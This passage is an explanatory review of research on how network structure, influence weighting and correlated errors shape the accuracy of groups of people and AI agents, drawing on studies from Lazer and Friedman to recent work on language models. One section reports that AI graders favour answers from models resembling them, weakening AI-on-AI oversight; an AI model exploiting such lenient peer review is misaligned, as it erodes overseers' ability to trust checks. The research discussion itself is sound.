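After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the ring groups, because most members had immediately copied the best model available. By the last round, both the average model and the best model were better in the ring groups in all eight trials. If the networks made no difference, the same type of group would lead in all eight trials less than 1% of the time. The ring groups' best models were on average 20% better than those of the fully connected groups. Four ring groups found the best possible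 model, but no fully connected group did.

Members of both kinds of group chose to explore equally often. The ring groups still found 36% more distinct models, because their members explored from more varied starting points.

This is strong evidence that the simulation's mechanism works in people who follow its rules, but the software largely enforced those rules. When a change made a model worse, the software returned the participant to the earlier model, so nobody could work through a worse model to reach a better one. Brackbill and Centola's supplement also shows that the eight trials used only three data sets, and that all four groups that found the best possible model used the sales data.

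Eight years earlier, Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a landscape that should favour slow networks. Groups with shorter paths between members did better. Each player could see three others in every network, so the experiments did not test whether more links would help.

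Differences in task difficulty could explain some of these disagreements. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Mason and colleagues in which dense groups did best on smooth landscapes and lattices did better as landscapes became more rugged. They also cite 2016 work by Derex and Boyd in which partially connected groups beat fully connected ones at innovations that combine separately developed lines of work. But task difficulty can't explain the Mason and Watts result, because they intended their landscape to be difficult.

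### What members see and what they copy

Centola offers two explanations for that result. The players were paid online workers who may not behave like professional researchers, and the game let them see how popular each solution was, so they may have followed the crowd. Centola ran the rival experiment and so is not neutral, but a simulation by other researchers supports the second explanation.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, put 100 simulated agents on ten networks, including all eight that Mason and Watts had used. Each agent looked at the solutions of three of its contacts and considered either the highest-scoring one or the most common one, depending on the rule being tested. It adopted that solution only if it scored higher than the agent's current one, and otherwise tried a single change to its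 current solution.

On complex problems, networks with long paths did better when agents copied the best contact, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but networks with short paths did better when agents copied the most common solution. Under the second rule, several agents must adopt a new solution before it can become the most common one in anyone's sample, so solutions spread slowly and agents have more time to explore. Short paths then help good solutions spread when they otherwise might not. Copying the most common solution also beat copying the best contact in every network tested.

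Mason and Watts's players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared. Barkoczi and Galesic infer, though they can't be sure, that the players used something like the second rule. They also found that even agents that followed the crowd did worse on complex problems when they looked at nine contacts instead of three, because larger samples led them to good solutions sooner and they explored less.

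However, copying the most common solution may not be the better rule when the best solution keeps moving, because a group may have no time to wait for a majority. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* describes an experiment in which people tracked a changing resource in a 3D environment. Groups succeeded mainly when members selectively copied those who were doing well.

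In all these simulations, linked agents share only finished solutions. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated groups whose members could also help each other. They gave 16 agents different skills, and each skill revealed different possible next steps from a given location. An agent could either copy its best neighbour or stay where it was and ask its neighbours what steps they could see from there.

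When agents only copied each other, those linked in a line did better than a fully connected group, whose best solution was worse than the same agents would have found alone. When agents only helped each other, the fully connected group did better on both its best and its average solution. But in groups that never copied, weaker members fell behind because nobody adopted the leader's discovery. Agents in a dense network could get the benefits of both helping and copying if they helped each other first and copied later. Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan (2024), in *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*, report a compatible finding from another simulation, in which a mix of skills improved results on complex tasks in dense networks and worsened them in sparse ones.

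The distinction between sharing conclusions and sharing facts or criticism may be the most useful one for anyone designing a group. The toxicologist can use the same link to send the charity worker a finished policy or to point out a danger in the charity worker's draft. Only the finished policy replaces the charity worker's idea with the toxicologist's. AI agents on hidden-profile tasks likewise did better when they forwarded facts than when they exchanged conclusions.

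### Links that help with facts and hurt with answers

Real problems often require a group to gather facts and interpret them at the same time. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, studied how each activity is affected by clustering, the extent to which a person's contacts are also linked to each other. In each of 51 runs, a group of 16 people had 25 minutes to work out the attacker, target, place and time of a fictional terrorist attack. Once a minute, participants could search a collection of 69 to 83 clues. They could also pass clues to their contacts and see their contacts' current answers. They earned money for every minute they had a right answer on record, but were not told which answers were right.

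The most informative comparison is between two networks with almost the same number of links, about 3.5 per person. One consisted of four tight groups of four with a few links between them. The other had fewer links inside the groups and more shortcuts across the network. These are the results for people doing the task for the first time, as estimated from a statistical model:

| | Tight groups | More shortcuts |
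|---|---|---|
| Searches per distinct fact found | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Distinct answers proposed | 35 | 41 |
| Earnings, compared with tight groups | – | 9% lower |

People in tight groups knew what their contacts had already found, so they duplicated fewer searches. They also copied each other's answers more, including wrong ones, so their answers varied less. The tight groups still did better overall, presumably because this task depended more on finding the clues than on interpreting them imaginatively. Shore and colleagues suggest that people gathering information should share it freely with their contacts but keep their working theories to themselves.

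Studies of teams outside the laboratory also have mixed results. *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies of teams with 3 to 15 members, in which teams with denser links did modestly better. It also cites studies that found a moderate density was best and others that found density made no difference. These are correlations, and teams may form more links because they work well. Work teams also have to coordinate and keep each other informed, which dense links make easier.

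### When a centralised network helps

Short paths could make centralised networks converge prematurely too, but the outer members of these networks have few links to each other, which can protect their independence. *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems* (Shore, Bernstein and Jang, 2019) reports an experiment that tested this with 1,620 people. Participants had 15 minutes to solve a murder mystery in which the early clues pointed to the wrong suspect. The clues that identified the murderer became available only later, when most people would probably have made up their minds.

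In a comparison of seven networks, four of them centralised, the centralised groups were better at abandoning the wrong suspect. The outer members faced less pressure to conform, so they were more likely to change their answers when new clues appeared. The central members saw these changes and spread the right answer to everyone else.

This worked only when the links ran in both directions. If central members influenced the others but couldn't see their answers, the advantage disappeared. An AI assistant that advises everyone on a team but passes nothing from one member to another would not provide this advantage either. Centralisation also remains riskier when a group is estimating a number.

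A central member can also help by gathering all the information in one place. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer describe experiments from around 1950 in which groups of five solved information-pooling problems better when connected as a star than when fully connected. But participants could use only one link at a time, so extra links made it harder to know whom to contact. A modern group can send a message to everybody at once, which removes much of the star's advantage.

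### Taking breaks from each other

A group can also keep the same network but change when its members communicate. People who work face to face usually alternate between meeting and working alone. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested whether these breaks help.

Participants in groups of three received maps of 25 cities and tried to find the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start, a well-known problem with many peaks. They had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve their routes, and earned 50 cents for each round in which they submitted the shortest route. Under constant contact, members saw the others' previous routes and their lengths in every round. Under intermittent contact, they saw them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and under no contact they never saw them.

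| | Constant contact | Intermittent contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Quality of the group's best route | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Average quality of all its routes | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Distinct routes tried by the group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |

In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, constant contact produced better routes on average than no contact, but the best route was worse. With intermittent contact, the average route was about as good as with constant contact, and the best route was about as good as with no contact. Intermittent contact did better than either alternative at finding the shortest route. Its lead over no contact could be chance, but its lead over constant contact was statistically significant after adjusting for the map and the participants' ability. On average, the excess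 length of routes over the shortest possible was roughly 40% greater with no contact than with intermittent contact.

Members in constant contact often got close to the shortest route and then stopped making progress. In 18.5% of their rounds, they had 22 or 23 of the 25 stretches right and nobody in the group had yet found the whole route, compared with 10.6% of rounds under intermittent contact. From these positions, members in constant contact improved their route 2.9% of the time, while those in intermittent contact did so 8.9% of the time.

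Breaks from contact helped even the leader, who had nobody better to copy. After a period apart, the others' routes were more likely to contain correct stretches that the leader's route lacked. The leader could borrow these stretches from routes that were worse overall, which wouldn't have been possible if the others had already copied the leader.

In a second set of trials, participants could reload their own best route with one click. This raised the average quality of routes but reduced the number of distinct ones by 20% to 29%, because people kept returning to routes they already had. The benefit of breaks in contact disappeared. Groups found the shortest route in 39.1% of trials with constant contact, 39.3% with intermittent contact and 38.1% with none.

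Intermittent contact is therefore a serious alternative to permanent dense links, at least for complex problems where people can combine parts of different solutions. Bernstein and colleagues don't expect it to help on problems with a single peak, or on problems so rugged that part of a good solution is useless in any other. They tested only groups of three on one schedule, so a larger group might need longer or shorter breaks. The chatbot panel could easily try it by having members write separate drafts, compare them, and then revise alone before meeting again.

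### Teams of AI agents

There is less evidence on AI teams, but it points in a similar direction. Hemmatian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shen and colleagues in which moderately sparse networks of language models performed best. They also cite Qian and colleagues (2025), who found that irregular networks outperformed regular ones, and Huang and colleagues, who found that adding agents brought diminishing returns.

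These results don't establish that dense AI teams fail for the reason Lazer and Friedman described. Dense links can also hurt by spreading one agent's mistake to all the others, even on a problem with a single peak. To tell the two causes apart, an experiment would have to track how many different solutions the agents try, as Brackbill and Centola did with people.

There is good reason to expect the human results to carry over in part to AI systems. Lazer and Friedman's agents had no human psychology, yet they converged prematurely just by copying better solutions and making small changes. A team of language models that works the same way on a complex problem should also converge prematurely.

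But sparse links and breaks preserve variety only if the group starts with some. Human participants tend to start with different ideas, and Brackbill and Centola assigned theirs different starting models. Several copies of one language model may all begin with much the same draft, and keeping them apart will then achieve little unless designers give them different instructions, information or underlying models.

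AI agents also usually have their earlier work in front of them. That helps them with hidden profiles, where people forget the facts, but the trials with the reload button suggest that it could narrow their search. An agent that starts again without its previous draft during a break might explore more. This would be easy to test, since designers can remove a draft from an agent's context.

Breaks are harder to time in a human-AI collective because AI agents exchange messages much faster than people do. A schedule that gives people time to think could still leave the agents in nearly constant contact. Hemmatian and colleagues point to teams in which a person acts as gatekeeper for a cluster of AI agents. The person's slower pace could keep different clusters from copying each other too soon, but the agents inside each cluster could still converge before the person has seen any alternatives.

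Another limit, for both people and AI, is that members in the simulations and in the experiments on routes and statistical models could see a score for each solution. Even Barkoczi and Galesic's crowd-following agents checked that a popular solution scored higher than their own before adopting it. AI agents that write software can often get such a score by running tests. The chatbot panel has no such score on a question of values. Its members see only which answer is popular and how confidently others defend it, so they have no comparable check against copying a worse answer.

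## How influence is weighted when members revise their estimates

Members estimating an unknown number also have no score to show whose guess is closest. Suppose the chatbot panel wants to know how many people, out of every 100 whom the chatbot refuses, go on to a worse source. Members can only compare guesses and decide how far to move towards each other. How far each member moves determines whose first guess counts most in the end, even if nobody meant to give anyone extra weight.

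### Averaging, round after round

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard mathematical description in 1974. Each member starts with an estimate and, in every round, replaces it with a weighted average of the current estimates they can see, which may include their own. A member's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round. In symbols, *p*ᵢ(*t*+1) = Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*), where *p*ⱼ(*t*) is member *j*'s estimate in round *t* and *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight that member *i* gives to member *j*.

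If information can get from every member to every other, and the estimates don't swing back and forth forever, the members all settle on the same weighted average of their starting estimates. A member's influence is their weight in that average. The members in this model are naive because they never account for hearing the same information twice by different routes.

Suppose the parent, the lawyer, the charity worker and the toxicologist guess 20, 30, 40 and 50, and an AI agent, the hub, guesses 60. Each person puts half their weight on the agent's estimate and half on their own, while the agent weights all five estimates equally. After one round, the agent has moved down to 40, the average of the five guesses, and the people have moved up to 40, 45, 50 and 55. After many rounds, everyone settles at about 44.6.

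One more round of averaging can't change where the group ends up, so a member's influence must equal the sum of the weights that all members give it, each multiplied by the influence of the member giving it. If the agent's influence is *h*, the four people share 1−*h*. The agent gives itself a weight of 0.2 and each person gives it 0.5, so *h* = 0.2*h* + 0.5(1−*h*). The agent therefore has 38% of the influence and each person has 15%. The agent has more than a fifth because it receives more weight than it gives out, even though it weights everyone equally.

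| How the agent sets its weights | Agent's influence | Each person's influence | Final estimate | Independent guesses whose average would be as reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on itself, 0.2 on each person | 38% | 15% | 44.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.6 on itself, 0.1 on each person | 56% | 11% | 48.9 | 2.8 |
| 1 on itself (it never revises) | 100% | 0% | 60 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the five starting guesses have independent errors of the same typical size. A plain average would then have the full reliability of five independent guesses, and any unequal weighting would make the group's estimate less reliable.

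### When a large group reaches the truth

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when naive averaging brings a very large group to the right answer. They assumed that each member starts with the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. The group's estimate then converges to the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, that member's error continues to affect the group's estimate however large the group becomes.

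Even a very large group can make unreliable estimates if one member has too much influence. If a million people each put half their weight on one member's estimate, and that member weights everyone equally, that member ends up with a third of the influence. The group's final estimate is then about as reliable as the average of nine independent guesses.

When links run both ways and members split their weight equally among everyone they hear, each member's influence is proportional to their number of links. Each member therefore has a sixth of the influence in both a six-member ring and a six-member complete network. If members count their own estimate equally with the others, both groups end at the plain average, but the complete network gets there in one round. So density speeds up agreement without making the estimate any better or worse. Golub and Jackson point out that fast agreement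 is not, in general, a sign of accuracy, because a group that copies one member also agrees at once.

The size of a member's direct audience can be a misleading measure of their influence. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, members stand in a line and give most of their weight to the person in front. If they give 75% to the person in front and 25% to the person behind, the member at the head of a long line ends up with about two thirds of the influence, although only one other person hears them directly. Golub and Jackson prove that a large group avoids such outcomes if no small set of members receives vastly more weight than it gives back, and if small sets also give some weight to the rest of the group.

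### An AI system that everyone consults

The last row of the table describes an AI system that every member consults and that gives the same answer whatever they think of it. In DeGroot's model, such a system eventually brings the whole group to its opinion, even if members trust it only a little. If each member gives it 10% of their weight, every round closes a tenth of the average gap between the members and the system, leaving about a third of the gap after ten rounds and about 4% after thirty. A short meeting would end long before the group moved that far, but people who consult the same assistant every day for a year might not notice how far they had moved.

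An agent that joins the discussion and revises its estimate has less influence than one that never revises, but only if it gives real weight to the other members' estimates. An agent that reads every objection and then repeats its first estimate has as much influence as one that reads nothing.

AI systems can also learn from people over a longer period, as developers train new versions on what people have written. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds such a system to DeGroot's model. The system starts with no opinion of its own and keeps a running average of people's beliefs. People then mix its output into their next estimates, so it redistributes influence among them, depending on whose beliefs it learns from.

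Acemoglu and colleagues divided the population into a majority and a minority, with more links within each group than between them. Even without AI, the majority has more than its share of influence, because its members have more people in their own group to link to. If two thirds of the population belong to the majority, its influence rises from 67% towards 80% as the groups become more segregated. They prove that if more than 80% of the AI system's training weight is on this majority, the system always makes the final estimate worse. Shifting most of the weight to the minority doesn't reliably fix this. When people rely on the system only lightly, the shift helps at moderate levels of segregation, but it does harm when the groups mix freely, because it overcorrects, and when they hardly communicate.

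How fast the AI system learns also matters. A system that updates quickly feeds people's current beliefs back to them, including distortions it has just helped create. Above a certain speed, essentially no choice of training weights improves on having no AI system in every network and usage pattern studied. With slower updating, some choices do. The networks covered by this proof include very segregated populations, and designers who knew their network exactly might do better.

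Several specialised AI systems, each learning only from the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic, improved the estimates on every topic in the model. Replacing them with one general system made the estimates on at least one topic worse. But the model assumes that designers already know which group is informed about each topic. The chatbot panel could reasonably guess that the toxicologist knows most about doses, but would have more trouble deciding whose estimate of what people do after a refusal should be used as training data.

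### Seeing other people's guesses

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what people do when they see each other's estimates. They split 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates on another two, and nothing on the rest. They earned money only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to agree with each other.

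When students could see other people's estimates, the spread of answers shrank sharply, but the error of the group's average hardly changed. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. A range that contained it had to include roughly one more student's estimate on each side of the middle than when students couldn't see each other's estimates. Yet students who had seen others' estimates gained more confidence in their own.

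Switzerland registered 198 murders that year, but a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary mean up to 838, while the geometric mean was 174. Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups by the geometric mean because it is calculated from the average of the guesses' logarithms, which limits the effect of huge numbers.

Under the algebraic rule from the ox competition, if the variance of the guesses falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' own errors must have fallen too. So the students did learn from each other, and the group's average was no worse for it. But their answers became much more alike without becoming collectively more accurate, which misleads anyone who relies on the group for advice and takes close agreement as evidence of accuracy.

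### Groups with and without a centre

An experiment that Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published in 2017 had a more encouraging result. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes it in full. The 1,360 participants looked at pictures and estimated, for example, the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They first answered alone, then revised their answer twice. Before each revision, those in the networks saw their contacts' average estimate.

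Each network had 40 people. In the decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of contacts. In the centralised ones, a randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else. Participants knew nothing about the shape of their network. Other groups of 40 revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. These are the changes between the initial and final answers:

| | Decentralised | Centralised, centre pulls towards the truth | Centralised, centre pulls away from the truth |
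|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the group's mean | Down 10% | Down 43% | Up 19% |
| Error of the group's median | Down 12% | Down 48% | Up 32% |

The centralised groups did not reliably improve overall, because gains under some central members offset losses under others. An inaccurate central member could still help. If the truth was 100 and the group's mean was 90, a central guess of 120 would pull the group in the right direction. In groups that revised without seeing others' answers, neither the mean nor the median changed significantly.

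The decentralised groups improved, although DeGroot's model predicts that equal members will settle on the plain average they started with. Becker found that members were not equal in practice. People whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, even after allowing for their tendency to start closer to their contacts. In DeGroot's model, if everyone has the same number of contacts and treats them equally, a person who gives others half as much weight as everyone else does has twice the influence. The more accurate people therefore drew the average towards their own answers. Groups in which accuracy and stubbornness were more strongly correlated also improved more. This correlation had no clear effect in the centralised groups, because the central person's influence outweighed everyone else's.

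The same mechanism could work against a group that includes AI agents. People often hold firm on a question because they know something about it, but an agent may hold firm because of how its developers trained it or how someone worded its instructions. Its stubbornness would then give it influence unrelated to its accuracy. A group could test for this by checking whether the agent revises its estimates less on the questions it gets right.

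### Why the two experiments disagree

Network shape can't explain why Lorenz and colleagues found no reliable improvement, because their groups had no centre either, and every student saw the same average or the same full list. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement. Simulations based on its published data support this, as does a later reanalysis by Madirolas and de Polavieja, which found that the more accurate students revised less. Lorenz and colleagues noted a slight fall in collective error, especially when students saw the average. They attributed this partly to the feedback, because the ordinary mean was inflated and pulled low guesses upwards.

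Answers became less varied in both experiments. In Becker's decentralised groups, the standard deviation of answers fell by 43%, while the error of the mean fell by only 10%. On those figures, the mean began about 0.7 standard deviations from the truth and ended about 1.1 of the new, smaller standard deviations away. The estimate improved, but the spread of answers became a worse guide to how wrong it might be. A group can get both the improved estimate and the better guide to its error by recording members' first, private answers and reporting their spread alongside the revised estimate.

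Other work suggests that neither result holds for every question. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a mathematical model that reproduces an earlier experiment's results, and concludes that the effect of social influence depends on how varied and how accurate the group is initially. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses data on 2,885 people from four experiments. It finds that a network's centralisation does not predict whether influence helps unless the distribution of starting estimates is also taken into account.

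### When talking helps

People in a meeting usually exchange more than numbers, and some talk much more than others. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021) argue in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* that open discussion therefore works like a centralised network, with whoever talks most or argues most persuasively at the centre, even when everyone can hear everyone else.

If influence is unrelated to accuracy, the member at the centre is in effect chosen at random. The chance that this member pulls the group in the right direction is then the proportion of members whose first estimates are on the same side of the group's mean as the truth. On the Swiss murders question, half of the students guessed 170 or less, far below the mean of 838. The truth was also below the mean, so most students could have improved the mean by dominating a discussion. If the truth had been 1,000, most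 of them would have made it worse.

To test this, Becker and colleagues recruited 4,000 people and put them in groups of 20. Each group answered one question. Half of the groups chatted online for three minutes. Members of the other groups saw each other's estimates and revised their own four times. The researchers chose some questions on which most people's estimates fell on the same side of the mean as the true answer, and others on which they did not.

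Discussion improved the group's mean in 69% of groups where most members started on the truth's side, but in only 40% of groups where most started on the other side. Groups were also more likely to improve if their most talkative member had started on the truth's side, though talkative members were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. The evidence that unequal talking explains the pattern is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself, because a direct test of whether it strengthens the majority's effect was inconclusive.

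Exchanging numerical estimates improved the mean in only 45% of groups, which is not statistically different from 50%. This weakens the case that decentralised networks reliably improve estimates. Groups in this experiment still tended to improve when their more accurate members revised their estimates less, but that condition did not hold often enough to produce an overall gain.

A group can't use the rule directly either, because without knowing the truth it can't be sure which side of the mean the truth is on. Past experience with similar questions may help. If people nearly always guess too low on some kind of quantity, and a few very high guesses don't push the mean above the truth, most members will be on the wrong side of the mean, and a talkative one will probably make the group's estimate worse. An AI agent in the discussion can have a larger effect, for better or worse, because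 it can easily post more messages than all the people together.

### Letting members choose whom to follow

In the experiments so far, researchers fixed the network or let whoever talked most have the most influence. In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (2020), Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues let members choose whose estimates to see. *The Wisdom of the Network* (2018), an early version of the paper, describes two experiments with 719 and 702 participants. Groups of 12 estimated the correlation shown in each of 20 scatter plots. Some groups had fixed networks, while in others members could change their links during the task. Depending on the group, members received no feedback, feedback on their own performance, or feedback on everyone's performance.

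When members could change their links and received feedback, groups adapted to biased and changing information, and their collective estimates could be more accurate than those of their best-performing member. Almaatouq and colleagues give two reasons. Members moved their links towards people who had done well, which gave those people's estimates more influence. Accurate members also resisted influence more, as in Becker's decentralised groups.

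These groups became more centralised, but because members had given the most influence to those with good track records. That is a much better basis for influence than chance or a talent for talking. Members could treat an AI agent the same way, giving it ordinary weight at first and adjusting that weight as its answers prove right or wrong.

People may move towards the most popular opinions they see rather than towards the average, as *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (2026) proposes. Someone who sees estimates of 10, 10, 10 and 50 would then move towards 10, whereas DeGroot's model with equal weights predicts a move towards 20. A lone hub with an unusual opinion would have less influence than it would under averaging, and several AI agents that give the same answer could have more.

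Choosing whom to follow also works only if members get feedback. The participants estimated 20 scatter plots in a row, and those with feedback could see who was doing well. The chatbot panel could get similar feedback on short-term forecasts, such as how many users will end a conversation after a refusal, by checking each forecast against the records a month later. If it instead asks how many overdoses a policy will prevent over ten years, its members will have to decide how much weight to give each other's estimates long before anyone knows who was right.

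## When members make the same mistakes

If every member of a group makes the same error, no way of weighting their estimates can remove it. Language models may make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text, much as people may when they have read the same misleading report. People who consult the same AI system may also pick up the same errors from it.

### How much averaging still helps

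A correlation of 0 between two members' errors means that one error gives no hint about the other, while a correlation of 1 means that the errors rise and fall in step. Suppose *n* members make errors of the same typical size σ, with an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The mean squared error of their average is then σ²(1 + (*n*−1)ρ)/*n*, compared with σ²/*m* for *m* independent members. Setting the two equal gives *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n*−1)ρ), the number of independent members that the group is worth:

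| Average correlation | 3 members | 10 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

When members' errors have a correlation of ρ, a group of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent members. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a typical ρ of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and reports a measured value of 0.77 for three language models. At 0.77, averaging ten models reduces the typical error by only 11%, compared with 68% for ten independent models.

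The formula describes how much averaging helps, not how good the members are, so one very good model can still beat ten independent but poor forecasters. It also assumes that each member's errors average out to zero over many questions. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the members share, and the correlation won't show it because it measures only how errors vary around each member's average error.

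### One adviser for a hundred people

Suppose 100 people estimate a number, with independent errors that are zero on average and have a standard deviation of 10. The average of their estimates has a typical error of 10/√100, or 1.0. Everyone then consults the same AI system, whose estimate is typically off by 5, and moves their own estimate 30% of the way towards the AI's.

Each person's new error is 0.7 times their old error plus 0.3 times the AI's. Because the two parts are independent, their squares add, and the typical error is √(7² + 1.5²), or 7.2, so everyone's estimate has become more reliable. In the group's average, the people's own errors mostly cancel and contribute only 0.7, but the AI's contribution of 1.5 doesn't cancel because it is the same for everyone. The average now has a typical error of √(0.7² + 1.5²), or 1.7, about the same as the average of only 36 people who hadn't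 consulted the AI.

| People in the group | Error of the average without advice | Error of the average with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 23 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Advice helps the group of four because the errors of so few people don't cancel out much. It starts to do more harm than good at around 23 people. In larger groups the harm is hard to spot, because the advice creates a correlation of only 0.04 between any two people's errors.

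This can happen even when nobody is gullible. Someone who wants to make their own estimate as accurate as possible should move it 80% of the way towards the AI's, since the AI's typical error is half of theirs. If all 100 people do so, their individual errors fall to 4.5, but the error of their average rises to 4.0. The group's average would be most accurate if each person gave the AI's estimate a weight of about 4%. As with the hub that never revises, the AI gets far more influence than it would as one member among many.

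These results depend on people's initial errors being unbiased and independent of one another and of the AI's error. They also depend on everyone seeing the same AI estimate and moving the same share of the way toward it. If people share a bias, advice can help even a large group. For instance, if all 100 people tended to guess 4 too high, the same advice would reduce the error of their average from 4.1 to 3.3. If the AI had the same bias, its advice would not reduce the group's bias.

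### Models from different companies

A group might try to avoid correlated errors by using models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how different such models are, using over 350 of them. For each pair, the researchers counted how often the two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They left out questions the models got right because accurate models agree on those anyway.

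Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on a public leaderboard, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often than others. So did pairs of accurate models, even after adjusting for company, so a group made up of each company's best model may be less varied than its list of suppliers suggests.

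Random choice is a low baseline, however, because test writers design wrong options to be tempting, so even independent people would agree on them more than a third of the time. Some answer keys may also contain mistakes, in which case accurate models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports an error similarity of 0.86 among models and 0.39 among people, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 is the maximum. Averaging raised the people's score from 0.55 to 0.61 and the models' from 0.61 to 0.65.

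People's errors aren't independent either. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses data in which people labelled photographs, judged emotions in video clips or forecast world events. In the photograph task, three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, compared with 2.7 times as often in the other two tasks. Forecasters on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than those on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training were not wrong together more often. People may not have been assigned to teams at random, but the pattern suggests that sharing information makes errors more alike than sharing a method does.

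Copies of a single model can make the same choice without communicating. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents each had to decide at random whether to take part, with a one-third probability of taking part. Four independent agents would all make the same choice 21% of the time. Four copies of a model called Luna, given identical prompts, did so 33% of the time.

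### Whether better models are more alike

Comparing models of different ability requires a measure that allows for their accuracy. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) start from the agreement expected by chance. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree 82% of the time, because both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. If they agree 91% of the time, which is halfway between chance and complete agreement, they score 0.5. For questions with more options, the measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly.

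On this measure, Goel and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The models were from early 2025 or before. The trend doesn't show whether this happened because the models shared training text, because they were trained in similar ways, or because the questions capable models still miss are the most misleading ones.

AI members also check each other less reliably when they are similar. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without giving the graders an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large model in Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions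 (51% against 41%). So if one of the panel's AI agents drafts a claim about overdoses and the other approves it, that approval is weaker evidence than approval from a reviewer that tends to make different mistakes.

Spiro's figure of 0.77 comes from forecasts rather than exam questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and Spiro calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the probability. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the average. All three models also overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts can't remove that bias.

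Part of the correlation comes from events nobody could have predicted. Two sensible forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will be off by the same 50 points whichever way it lands. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people comes from 2014 work by Mannes and colleagues, not from these 568 questions, so the true difference between models and people could be smaller than it appears. Averaging the three models still gains little, whatever causes the correlation.

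### Questions that every model fails

A group can't vote for the right answer if no member gives it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. The best model solved 83.6% of the problems. All 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2%, so no method that picks one of the models' answers could have solved more than 94.8%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate of joint failure could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

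The usual correlations between pairs of models would have led one to expect fewer joint failures. Chen fitted several statistical models to the pairwise data, and they predicted that all 67 would fail on at most 2.6% of the problems. A small example shows how pairwise figures can mislead. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question, and two groups of three models fail as follows:

| Kind of question | Models that fail in group 1 | Models that fail in group 2 |
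|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None |
| 2 | B | A and B |
| 3 | C | A and C |
| 4 | A, B and C | B and C |

In both groups, each model is wrong half the time, and any two models' errors have zero correlation. But a majority vote is right on three of the four kinds of question in group 1 and only one in group 2. Someone who always knew which model to trust would be right on three kinds in group 1 and all four in group 2.

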